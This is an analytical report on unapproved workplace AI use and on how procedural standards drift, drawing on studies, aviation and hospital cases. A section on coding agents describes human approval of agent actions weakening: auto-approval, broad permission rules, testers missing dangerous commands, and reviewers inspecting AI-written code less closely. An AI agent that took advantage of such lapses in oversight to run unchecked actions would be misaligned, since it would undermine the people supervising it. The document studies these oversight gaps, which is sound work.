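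Reviewers also penalize AI use when they judge finished work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Those who believed the programmer had used AI rated that person's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found no such differences by age or gender. Both results could be right, because Reif's participants read short descriptions of employees while Acar's reviewed actual code. Still, employers can't safely assume that disclosing AI use harms everyone equally.

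Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether expecting to be judged changes what people do when money is at stake. In July 2025 he hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations and promised the best of them more work at double the pay. Some knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

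| | AI use hidden from evaluator | AI use visible to evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers gave up accuracy to look less dependent on AI, even though Almog had told them the evaluator would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same AI-assisted task. Telling some of them that the evaluator knew about their strong record didn't help. Their fear had some basis. When Almog later had returning workers rate one another, they marked a person down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer.

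In Almog's study, workers used the AI less because they couldn't hide their use. Rule-breaking can't explain this, since their employer supplied the AI and wanted them to use it. An employee with a chatbot on a private phone has an easier option, which is to keep using it and say nothing.

The penalty for admitting AI use may already be changing. Schilke and Reimann write in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that they don't know whether it will fade as AI becomes common. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, argues that AI use reveals less about a person once it is standard practice. The preferences of frequent users in the hiring experiment also suggest that the penalty could fade. Most of the judges in these experiments, however, knew the person only from a name or a description,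 and a manager who has worked with someone for ten years may react quite differently.

### How silence misleads everyone else

When most users don't mention their AI use, their colleagues have to guess how common it is, and can guess too low or too high. Xia and colleagues interviewed a data analyst who had assumed that only junior people like himself used AI, and was surprised to learn that his boss did. A cybersecurity engineer thought that "everyone uses AI in one way or another" but that nobody admitted it while the company's rules were still in draft.

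If six people in a team of ten use a chatbot for client reports, and each has a one-in-five chance of mentioning it, there is a 26 percent chance that nobody does and a 39 percent chance that only one does. In about two out of three such teams, the manager hears of at most one user and sees no need for a rule.

An employee in that team who thinks she is the only one using AI has a good reason to keep hiding it. A colleague who thinks everyone does it may take the lack of objections for consent, but nobody has objected because nobody knows. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people misread what their group does or believes because each of them keeps quiet. Either belief lets the practice continue without anyone comparing it with the original standard.

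The University of Chicago's student survey can't show whether people more often overestimate or underestimate how many of their peers use AI. The public broadcaster KQED points out that administrators who don't know this risk basing policies on assumptions. Overestimates would be a problem because someone who believes that nearly all colleagues use AI may start using it to keep up.

When team members do talk about their AI use, they can learn from one another. One of Xia's software engineers found out at a weekly meeting that Copilot could write tests for his code. He could also have learned there that it sometimes gets them wrong.

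### Excuses people make to themselves

Some employees knowingly break rules and still think of themselves as responsible. Criminologists use the term neutralization for the excuses that let people do this. Siponen and Vance (2010) applied the idea to information security and tested it alongside the threat of punishment. They asked employees how far they agreed that violating the company's security policy was acceptable under certain conditions, and found that neutralization helped explain intentions to violate it.

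Several of these excuses fit AI use closely:

- Denial of responsibility covers claims such as that a violation is acceptable "if the policy is not advertised" or if the employee doesn't understand it. An employer invites this one when its AI rules sit in draft for a year.
- Denial of injury means that breaking the rule is fine "if no harm is done". Managers use it too. One Australian interviewee said that a leak of internal material was "just not nearly as important for us" as a leak of customer data.
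- The defence of necessity holds that there was no other way to get the work done. In BlackFog's survey, 63 percent thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option, according to Professional Security's *Risks of shadow AI*.
- The metaphor of the ledger treats good work as credit. Someone who has saved the company forty hours this month may feel entitled to skip one form.

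Agreeing that it is acceptable to break a rule is already quite close to intending to break it, so we would expect the two answers to go together anyway. Surveys like this also can't easily show whether an employee accepted the excuse before starting to use the chatbot or found it afterwards. And they record what people intend to do, which may differ from what they do at work.

An employee's excuse for breaking a rule can also be true. Soliman and Mohammadnazar (2022), in *New Insights into the Justifiability of Organizational Information Security Policy Noncompliance*, ask whether breaking a security policy can sometimes be justified and not merely excused. An investigator can often check the employee's reason directly. If an employee says that the approved assistant can't read scanned contracts, the investigator can test it with one. If the assistant fails, the employer has found a fault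 in its tool. If it works, the employee may not have known and may need training, or may have had another reason that is still worth finding out.

### Matching causes to evidence

Two employees who send contracts to the same free chatbot may leave identical entries in a network log but have different reasons. One has waited four months for an answer to her request for an approved tool, while the other has an approved tool but copies his director, who uses the free one. Asking them why is a sensible start, but people don't always know or admit their reasons, so it helps to look for independent evidence too. Most real cases will match more than one row of this table.

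| Cause | Evidence that would reveal it | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Use rises before deadlines or after staff leave, and the team can't finish its normal workload without AI | Workload, staffing and deadlines |
| Approved tools are missing or worse | Staff do the same task with both tools, and the approved one fails or takes much longer | Better tools or functions |
| Easy access | Staff use whatever is already open on the phone or in the browser, and never looked for an approved tool | Technical barriers, or equally easy access to an approved tool |
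| Slow approval | Dates show that use began while a request was waiting for a decision | A faster approval process, or temporary exceptions with an end date |
| Unclear or unknown rules | Staff and managers give different answers when asked separately about the same example | Written rules with examples, and training |
| Features that vendors switch on | Use appears across many accounts on the date of a software update | Control of settings and review of updates |
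| Leaders' example | Leaders' own records show unapproved or unlabeled use, and staff know about it | Leaders follow and enforce the same rules |
| Fear of looking lazy or incompetent | Staff report much more use in anonymous surveys than to their managers | Changes in how managers judge and credit AI-assisted work |
| Wrong beliefs about colleagues | Estimates of colleagues' use differ widely from the measured rate | Sharing the measured rate and discussing AI use openly |
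| Excuses | Staff know the rule, but the reason they give for breaking it fails a simple check | Discussion of that particular excuse |

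## How to tell that the accepted standard has slipped

Drift is a change in what people regard as good enough, and it shows in the steps they leave out. An employer can't detect it just by knowing how many people use AI and why. In one firm, the number of users may stay at 300 all year while one team after another stops opening the sources. In another, AI use may double while everyone keeps checking every figure. A headcount would make the first firm look safer, although it is the one drifting.

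An investigator can measure it in four steps:

1. **Recover the original standard in writing.** Find the dated document that applied before the habit began. For AI this could be the assessment that approved the tool, an agent's first permission settings, or an older duty such as checking a report against the file. Nobody can measure "use AI responsibly", but anyone can count how often a sender opened the cited sources.
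2. **Choose steps that leave a record**, preferably one that a system creates as people work.
3. **Count how often people did each step**, out of all the times they should have. Count permitted exceptions too, because an exception that a manager grants every week has become the practice.
4. **Compare the result with the original standard.** Last quarter's figure can reveal a sudden change, but it may already include years of slippage.

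It also helps to ask staff and managers separately the same questions about short examples, such as whether they would send a certain letter without opening the file, and to repeat the questions a year later. The answers are only self-reports, but they can show whether people who skip a step still think they should do it.

### Two complete checks in 176 takeoffs

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had left the gust lock on, which holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still while the aircraft is parked. The manufacturer's checklist calls for pilots to move these surfaces to their limits after starting the engines, which would have revealed the lock.

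For its report *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined recorder data from the aircraft's last nine months of flights, all by the same two pilots. They had made a complete control check before 2 of 176 takeoffs and a partial one before 16. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists each check by takeoff number, so we can divide the record into four equal blocks.

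| Takeoffs | Complete checks | Partial checks | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–44 | 2 | 9 | 33 |
| 45–88 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| 89–132 | 0 | 3 | 41 |
| 133–176 | 0 | 2 | 42 |

A manager who compared each block with the one before would have seen one sharp drop and then steady results. The checklist required 44 complete checks per block, and the crew made none in the last three blocks.

The first block is also an unsound baseline. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times, several years earlier, remembered a complete check before every flight. That is one person's memory of a few flights, but it suggests that most of the slippage happened before the recording began.

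The company could have found all this without a crash. The recorder stored its data on a removable card, but the company had no program for reading it. The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and threatened dismissal for ignoring procedures, but the chief pilot, who had to enforce these rules, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The company also passed a safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not watch a flight. They relied on annual simulator tests as proof that the pilots used checklists properly.

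The NTSB had little direct evidence of the pilots' reasons, but it suggested that a check that never finds anything comes to seem unimportant, and that two people who work almost entirely with each other can drift from procedure together. These two had flown as a pair for 84.5 percent of the aircraft's hours in 2013 and all of them in 2014. Large airlines keep pairing pilots with new colleagues, which makes private habits harder to establish but doesn't prevent them. Observers on more than 20,000 airline flights saw at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49 percent of them.

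The skipped check was only one cause of the crash. Gulfstream designed the lock to hold the throttles back, but in tests on other aircraft of the type, they moved three to four times as far as intended. The crew also took too long to abandon the takeoff.

### How common the habit was

The NTSB thought this crew "may not have been an outlier" and asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. In *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), the association analysed 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check on 22,458 flights and no check on 2,923, which together make up 17.66 percent of the flights.

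The Bedford pilots were therefore unusual in how often they skipped the check entirely, which they did before 90 percent of their takeoffs, compared with 2 percent in the wider sample. But skipping part of the check was ordinary. The true rate across business aviation may well have been higher than 17.66 percent, because only about 1 percent of operators had a program for monitoring flight data, and those operators probably cared more about procedure than most.

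An average like this also doesn't show who is responsible. Every crew might skip something on one flight in six, or one crew in six might do so on every flight. The two cases need different remedies, so an employer measuring AI use should look at teams separately, provided they are large enough that individuals can't be identified.

The monthly rate moved between 13.35 and 21.99 percent without settling at a lower level. It averaged 17.66 percent up to the NTSB's final report and 17.58 percent in the three months after it. The share of flights with no check at all fell from 2.80 to 1.47 percent after the crash, but had risen to 2.03 percent by the end of 2015. Anyone who stopped counting in October 2014, the best month, would have reported an improvement that did not last.

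### Barcodes on the doorjamb

Unlike a flight recorder, which measures how far the rudder moved, most workplace systems record only that somebody clicked or scanned something, and people can often produce that record without doing the step. In hospital barcode systems, a well-studied example, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's label, and the computer checks that they match.

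For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at American hospitals and analysed one month of logs from four of them. Staff were supposed to scan to confirm every time they gave medication.

| December 2005 | Total | Nurse overrode the system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines given | 307,698 | 31,772 | 10.3% |
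| Occasions for identifying a patient | 142,203 | 6,035 | 4.2% |

The logs counted only the departures that nurses declared. The researchers also saw spare copies of patients' barcodes stuck to carts and doorjambs or hanging from nurses' belts. When a nurse scans one of those, the log shows a normal identification even though nobody has confirmed who is in the bed. Koppel and colleagues found 15 kinds of workaround, and several of them, such as muting the alarm, could leave a log that showed nothing wrong.

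The system asked nurses for a reason for each override. For 24,620 of the medicines, the reason was that the barcode would not scan, and for 5,062 there was no readable barcode. For patient scans, the main reasons were missing or damaged wristbands (3,631) and equipment failures such as dead batteries (1,334). Some entries fall under more than one cause. If the reasons are true, most overrides came from faulty labels and equipment, and the nurses may have valued scanning as much as ever. But a nurse who has watched the scanner fail all week might stop trying and give the same reason. A hospital could check by collecting and scanning a sample of the packages reported as unscannable.

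Watching people at work can reveal much more than a log. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study of 44 nurses giving 884 medicines, which found departures from the barcode policy in more than half of observations. The study counted more kinds of departure than the American logs did, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much logs miss.

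If an employer makes staff tick "I have checked the sources" before sending an AI-assisted report, the tick is weak evidence, because staff can tick the box without checking. A record that the sender opened each source is better, though people can open a document without reading it. The best evidence comes from planting a known error and seeing whether anyone catches it.

### Approving an agent's actions

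AI agent software can record every request for permission and every answer. Anthropic has published figures on these requests and answers for its coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default setting asked the user to approve each action, so that setting can serve as the original standard.

New users turned on full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 percent of the agent's steps to 9 percent. Anthropic suggests that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes "a steady accumulation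 of trust", but adds that some users may just be adjusting the product to their taste. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

Practice has moved away from the original setting. Whether it has become less safe depends on what users catch, which approval rates don't measure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 percent. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of all requests, almost the same as the 100 percent approved by someone who never reads them. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users read less or that the agent makes fewer bad requests.

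Anthropic also ran a test with a known right answer. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This test is much better evidence about supervision than an approval rate, though it has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Their attention fell within a single session, which is closer to fatigue than to a standard that slips over months. Anthropic was also using the result to justify a change to its product.

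Other figures suggest that users supervise with some skill. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. They seem to save their attention for the decision where their judgment matters most. Someone who reads the plan closely and interrupts when the agent strays may well supervise it better than a beginner who approves 200 commands in a row. That approach fails when an action is too fast to interrupt, like the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

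The stronger sign of drift is in the settings files. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a permission request, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In practice, many of these rules allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off. These users may have good reasons, but they can't supervise requests they no longer see. An employer can read these rules on its own computers and ask who decided each was safe.

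### Reviewing what the agent wrote

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change goes in. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public projects.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
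|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Over the same period, approval of human-written changes in these projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent would still inspect its code as closely as before. That argument isn't very strong, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

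They found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts somewhat against the idea that the agents simply got better. But experience and date increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same effect after also controlling for the size of each change, but it uses the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation.

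*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI, much the same as in early 2024, before coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the change than on whether AI was used.

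The lowest rate was for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who show the strongest signs of automation. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of their changes, compared with 80 percent for everyone else. The fleet operators' rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, so it has fallen by roughly 20 points, a large drop, but less than the 50-point gap between the groups. These companies may follow different rules for their private code. Anthropic staff told Willison that inside the company "almost every single person uses auto mode", in which software screens the agent's actions and the user no longer approves each one.

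### Twice the output, the same share undone

A firm can also measure how the work turns out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise.

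This is good evidence against the assumption that a sudden flood of AI-written code must be worse code. The measure could still miss several things:

- A constant share of twice as many changes means twice as many bad ones. If 1 percent of changes were reverted, 100 developers would go from about 21 reverts a month to 44.
- Developers often repair a faulty change with another change, which leaves no revert to count.
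- A security flaw may stay hidden for years, and the newest changes have had the least time to fail.
- Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it. If reviewers look less closely, the revert rate could stay level, or even fall, while the code gets worse.

A revert rate is most useful alongside a measure of how well reviewers catch errors. If reviewers still catch as many planted errors as before and the revert rate stays level, the firm has fairly strong evidence that its standard has held.

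### Learning or drift

People may also check less because they have learned that a check is unnecessary. Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish this kind of learning from drift in the safety policies of AI developers. A company that is learning would change its policy in response to new safety information, and would refine or strengthen the thresholds at which a model needs more protection. A company that is drifting would change its policy after competitive events, such as a rival's release, and its rules would become more permissive over time. The researchers haven't yet carried out this test.

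Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default shows how hard it can be to tell whether a standard changed for safety or commercial reasons. The company had new safety information. Its screening software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the software let through, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But Anthropic also says that business customers on auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which is a commercial reason to make the same change.

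When both motives are present, we can't tell them apart by timing, so it makes sense to look at the evidence. The test could have produced a result unfavorable to auto mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That looks more like learning than drift, although one in nine dangerous commands still got through.

In an ordinary firm, the changes to examine are exceptions rather than policy revisions, and the pressure comes from deadlines rather than competitors. Each time someone skips a check, widens an agent's permissions or uses a tool on a new kind of data, the firm should record the date, the reason given at the time and what had happened in the weeks before. If the team is learning, changes follow a test result or incident review that applies to particular cases, and some make the rules stricter. If the team is drifting, exceptions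 cluster before deadlines or after people leave, and nobody can produce evidence for them.

The reason for a change has to be on record beforehand, because people can easily think of a safety argument for something they have already done. If a team skips checks under pressure and never resumes them, its standard has changed. A team that skips checks in the last week of the quarter and resumes them the following week has too much work, but its standard may be the same.

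### One team over four quarters

A hypothetical team at an insurance company uses an approved AI assistant to draft letters about customers' claims. When the company approved the assistant, it put in writing that the sender must open the claim file before sending each letter, a second person must read the letter, and the sender must store the AI's draft. The document system records all three steps.

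Each quarter the company examines a random sample of 200 letters. It also plants 20 false details in other drafts and holds those letters back from customers.

| What the company counts | Original standard | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender opened the claim file | 200 | 190 | 181 | 171 | 160 | Drift |
| Second person read the letter | 200 | 197 | 195 | 82 | 79 | Learning |
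| Sender stored the AI's draft | 200 | 186 | 181 | 187 | 183 | Chance |
| Sender caught the planted error | 20 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 9 | Drift |

The number of stored drafts varies by at most 6. With samples of this size, chance can easily produce a difference of up to about 11 letters between two quarters, so there is no sign of a trend. The team still falls about 8 percent short of the standard every quarter, and the company should find out why.

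The number of opened files falls by 9, then 10, then 11. Each fall is small enough to be chance, so a manager who compared each quarter only with the one before could dismiss all three. But over the whole year the number falls by 30, more than twice what chance would readily explain. By the original standard, 40 letters in 200 now fail because the sender did not open the file.

The senders caught 16 planted errors in the first quarter and 9 in the fourth. If they had only learned which letters don't need the file, they should have caught about as many in both quarters. A drop that large would happen by chance about one time in twenty, so this is only moderate evidence by itself.

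The dates strengthen the case. The team leader allowed ten exceptions to the file check that year, and six came in the last two weeks of a quarter, just before the company counts how many claims each team has closed. Those weeks make up two thirteenths of the year, so if deadlines had no influence, we would expect one or two exceptions in them. Six or more would occur by chance about once in 600 times. None of the ten followed a test or assessment.

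Second readings fell by far the most, from 195 letters to 82, but the company had evidence to justify the change. In the second quarter, second readers found no serious errors in 600 letters whose senders had opened the file, so the true rate of serious errors in such letters is probably below 0.5 percent. The company then changed the rule in writing to require a second reading only for letters that refuse a claim. The sample contained 83 of these in the third quarter and 80 in the fourth, and a second person read all but one each time.

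However, that test covered only letters whose senders had opened the file. In the fourth quarter, 120 letters in the sample no longer needed a second reading. If senders skipped the file for one in five of those, as they did overall, about 24 letters reached customers without either check. The company should bring back the second reading for letters whose file nobody opened, at least until senders are opening the files again.

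## Whether to block tools or supply approved ones

An employer that finds staff pasting work into a free chatbot can block the site, supply an approved tool, or both. Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns teams to these policies, or one that gives some teams a tool earlier than others and compares their unapproved use. The evidence comes from one vendor's customers, interviews, and organizations' own accounts of policies they had tried.

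### The case for blocking

Only one of the 27 Australian infrastructure operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied reported no shadow AI. Its interviewee credited a block on all unapproved AI tools, which the operator had imposed early in ChatGPT's rise. The operator also had databases from the 1980s, so its staff probably had as much reason as anyone to want outside help. An early block may work better than a late one because staff have not yet formed a habit of using the tools. Such a habit kept ChatGPT in use at operators whose policies came later.

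Netskope's data covers many more organizations. Over a year, the number of AI apps the vendor tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600, but the number the average organization uses rose only from 6 to 8. Netskope attributes this small rise to organizations blocking apps, which 90 percent of them do.

That comparison makes blocking look more powerful than it is, because the 1,600 apps are everything on Netskope's list, and no workforce would try most of them. Netskope also reports that the average organization blocks 10 AI apps that its staff have tried to open, which allows a fairer estimate. Without those blocks, the average organization might have used 18 apps instead of 8, so blocking may have removed more than half. This estimate is rough, since staff may use some of the 8 only because they could not open their first choice. Using fewer apps also doesn't necessarily reduce risk, since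 everyone at a firm could be sending customer files to the same chatbot.

Even people who get around a block usually find it harder to send large amounts of data, an advantage that a count of apps or users misses. The temporary employee in New South Wales uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows at once, which would have been very tedious to photograph with a phone. Suppose a firm blocks a chatbot that 100 employees use. If 60 of them stop and 40 move to their phones and each send a tenth as much text as before, the number of users falls by 60 percent but the amount of text falls by 96 percent. These figures are invented, but a block that many people evade could still prevent most of the leakage.

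### Use that moves to phones and home computers

A network log would show all 100 of those employees as having stopped. This is the main objection to blocking, and several of the Australian interviewees raised it. One said that if a ban drove staff to their own phones and computers, the employer could no longer see what they were doing or talk to them about it. Such conversations can be useful. When staff at one operator said they preferred ChatGPT or Claude, they were told they could switch on some of those models in Copilot, which they already had.

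The objection also weakens the best example of successful blocking. The interviewee who reported no shadow AI could only report what somebody had observed, and a block on company equipment makes any remaining use harder to observe. That operator may have had the lowest informal use of the 27, or it may have been the least able to see it. An anonymous survey that covered phone use could have shown which was true.

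Nobody knows how much use moves to other devices when an employer blocks a tool. Most of the interviewees worked for operators that had not tried a comprehensive block, so their claim that use would move was a prediction, and it also justified the policy they had chosen. They may well be right, since nearly everyone has a phone with a chatbot on it. But some people who would use a chatbot in a work browser won't bother to retype a document on a phone, and others will stop because they take the block as a clear sign that the employer objects.

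Sensitive data can reach an employee's own device. Bello and Hastings describe a community bank where an employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the incident to the US securities regulator in May 2026, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Nothing suggests that an earlier block drove the employee to use a personal device, so this isn't a case of displacement. For personal devices, tightening access matters more than blocking sites, because a block on the bank's network can't stop an employee who has the records from uploading them at home.

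### A model in which prohibition is only a memo

Bello and Hastings also modeled how well employers control AI use on personal accounts, and they conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level. This result follows from how they define prohibition, so it isn't evidence against blocking.

The model has five levels of maturity. The lowest is called prohibition, and its definition is "policy / ban only", with no technical controls at all. Higher levels add technical controls from seven families, such as data loss prevention software and web gateways that can block AI sites. The model then calculates a gap, which stands for the share of the protection in published AI risk frameworks that an employer can't enforce when the accounts belong to its employees:

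gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × number of control families in use ÷ 7)

The gap starts at 0.77, with no controls in use. Prohibition is this starting condition, so the gap under prohibition stays at 0.77.

The result is very different for a ban the employer enforces. The third row of this table is not one of the model's five levels, but anyone can calculate it with the same formula.

| Policy | Control families in use | Gap |
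|---|---|---|
| Written ban with no controls (level 1) | 0 | 0.77 |
| Approved ways of using AI, with data scanning, data loss prevention and a web gateway (level 3) | 3 | 0.47 |
| Total ban on AI, enforced with the same three controls | 3 | 0.47 |
| All seven families (level 5) | 7 | 0.08 |

The formula counts only controls, so the gap is the same whether or not the employer permits AI. The model therefore can't show that supplying tools works either. Training and approved alternatives appear in the description of the levels, but Bello and Hastings gave them no numerical weight because they had no sound basis for choosing one.

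The researchers acknowledge most of this. They call the model directional, say that they chose its parameters from the literature or by assumption, and acknowledge that its structure guarantees the upward trend. They also argue, separately from the model, that a ban doesn't remove the reason people turned to the tool. That is plausible and fits what users report, but the model adds no evidence for it. The model does support the narrower and fairly obvious point that a memo nobody enforces offers little protection.

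### Samsung's temporary ban

Samsung Electronics is probably the best-known case of an AI ban. It doesn't clearly show that bans fail, though people often cite it as proof. The company had allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT to fix problems in source code, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Bello and Hastings recount that three engineers submitted confidential source code, algorithms for detecting defects and a meeting transcript within about twenty days in 2023.

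All three incidents occurred in the chip division, but another division set the strictest rule. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that the chip division told its staff not to use generative AI for work. KED Global describes that as a sharp restriction but not a total ban. The division that makes phones and appliances then banned such tools on company computers, tablets and phones from May 1. Samsung evidently foresaw that use might move to personal devices, where it could only ask staff to comply. The division's memo asked them not to upload anything about the company from their own devices, and threatened offenders with dismissal.

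Samsung gave a sensible reason for the ban in its memo. It worried that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it (The Japan Times, 2023). In a company survey, 65 percent of respondents agreed that AI services posed a security risk. Samsung also accepted that staff used chatbots to work more efficiently, and promised to build its own tool for translation, summaries and code.

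Samsung's ban was supposed to be temporary, but its phone and appliance division did not officially open ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to staff until June 12, 2026, more than three years later (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). The chip division had not yet set a date. Ten days after Nam's report, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that all of the company's employees in Korea would get ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex, which would include the chip engineers there.

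None of these accounts includes the number of employees who used outside chatbots during the ban, so we can't tell whether it failed. Samsung said it made the change to speed up its use of AI and let people choose the tools that suit their work. It had supplied an approved in-house platform called Gauss during the ban, but decided this was not enough. Gauss remains in use because it connects to the company's internal systems.

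The case also shows that permitting a tool does not by itself prevent leaks, because the leaks happened while Samsung permitted ChatGPT. The version Samsung allows in 2026 has data protection, account management and security controls, according to OpenAI, which sells it. Those controls are the main difference from what Samsung allowed in 2023.

### The case for supplying a tool

One of the Australian interviewees said that staff whose employer gives them no AI tools will "find a way" to get some. An approved tool gives staff a legitimate way to save time, and it comes with a contract and usage logs that a private account lacks. It also makes blocking other tools later easier to defend, because staff still have one that does the same job.

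Netskope's figures on accounts look like strong support. In a year, the share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 percent, while the share on accounts their organization manages rose from 25 to 62 percent. The share using both rose from 4 to 9 percent.

But the number of AI users at the average organization tripled in the same year. For an organization that began with 100 users, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

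| | Before, of 100 users | After, of 300 users | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a personal account | 78 | 141 | Up 81% |
| Used a managed account | 25 | 186 | Up more than sevenfold |
| Used both | 4 | 27 | Up almost sevenfold |

The share of users on personal accounts fell by two fifths, but the number of people using them rose by about 80 percent. For an employer worried about leaks, the number matters more than the share, because each of those people can send out a customer file.

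Netskope treats the growing overlap between personal and managed accounts as a sign that approved tools lack something people want. But the share of managed users who also used a personal account hardly changed over the year, going from 16 percent (4 of every 25) to 15 percent (9 of every 62). So about six in seven people who use a managed account don't use a personal one where Netskope can see it. This is the most encouraging figure for supplying approved tools, although many of those people may never have used a personal account.

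We can't tell from Netskope's figures whether the approved accounts reduced the use of personal ones, because that depends on how many of the 200 new users would have started using AI anyway. If all of them would have, and 78 percent of all users had used personal accounts, 234 people would have been on personal accounts. The actual number was 141, which would be a reduction of 40 percent. But a tool from the employer also attracts people who would not otherwise have tried AI. If 120 of the new users started only because of the approved tool, the organization would have had 180 users without it, about 140 of them on personal accounts. In that case, the tool increased AI use without reducing the number of people on personal accounts.

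The same organizations were also blocking apps during the year, which may have caused some of the shift. Staff may have moved their private accounts to phones that Netskope doesn't monitor. Netskope's customers may also have changed, and firms that buy this kind of security software are probably keener on control than most. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. We would need to compare these organizations with similar ones that did not supply a tool over the same period.

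Supplying approved tools also has limits that better data wouldn't remove. Several Australian operators, including the one whose interviewee made the remark about people finding a way, had introduced Copilot and found that staff still used public tools. Some of the health-care staff surveyed by Wolters Kluwer (2026) used unapproved AI because it worked better than the approved products, and others were just curious. An approved tool that is only adequate won't satisfy the first group, and the second may want to try whatever is new. Other people may avoid an approved tool because their employer can see the logs. Similarly, Almog's freelancers used AI less when the evaluator could watch them.

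Approving a tool also doesn't ensure that anyone checks its output. The West Midlands Police report would have included the same invented football match even if Copilot had been fully authorized.

### Hospitals that supplied a chatbot

Hospitals have a strong reason to supply AI tools, because staff want help with paperwork that is full of patient data. Some hospitals have published how much their staff used the tools they supplied.

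At Stanford Medicine Children's Hospital, staff had 30,503 conversations with an approved chatbot between April 2024 and February 2025, or nearly 100 a day. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* reports users in 239 roles, from nursing and training to IT. These figures exclude most physicians, because the affiliated university employs them and gives them another chatbot.

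An employer that budgets for a whole workforce based on an enthusiastic pilot could overestimate use several times over. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes an assistant that runs on a hospital's own servers inside its patient record system. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it, about 17 each. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations in five months, or about 3 per person per month. The drop doesn't mean that people lost interest, because the pilot physicians may have been unusually keen and some later users joined partway through. More than half of the users were active every week.

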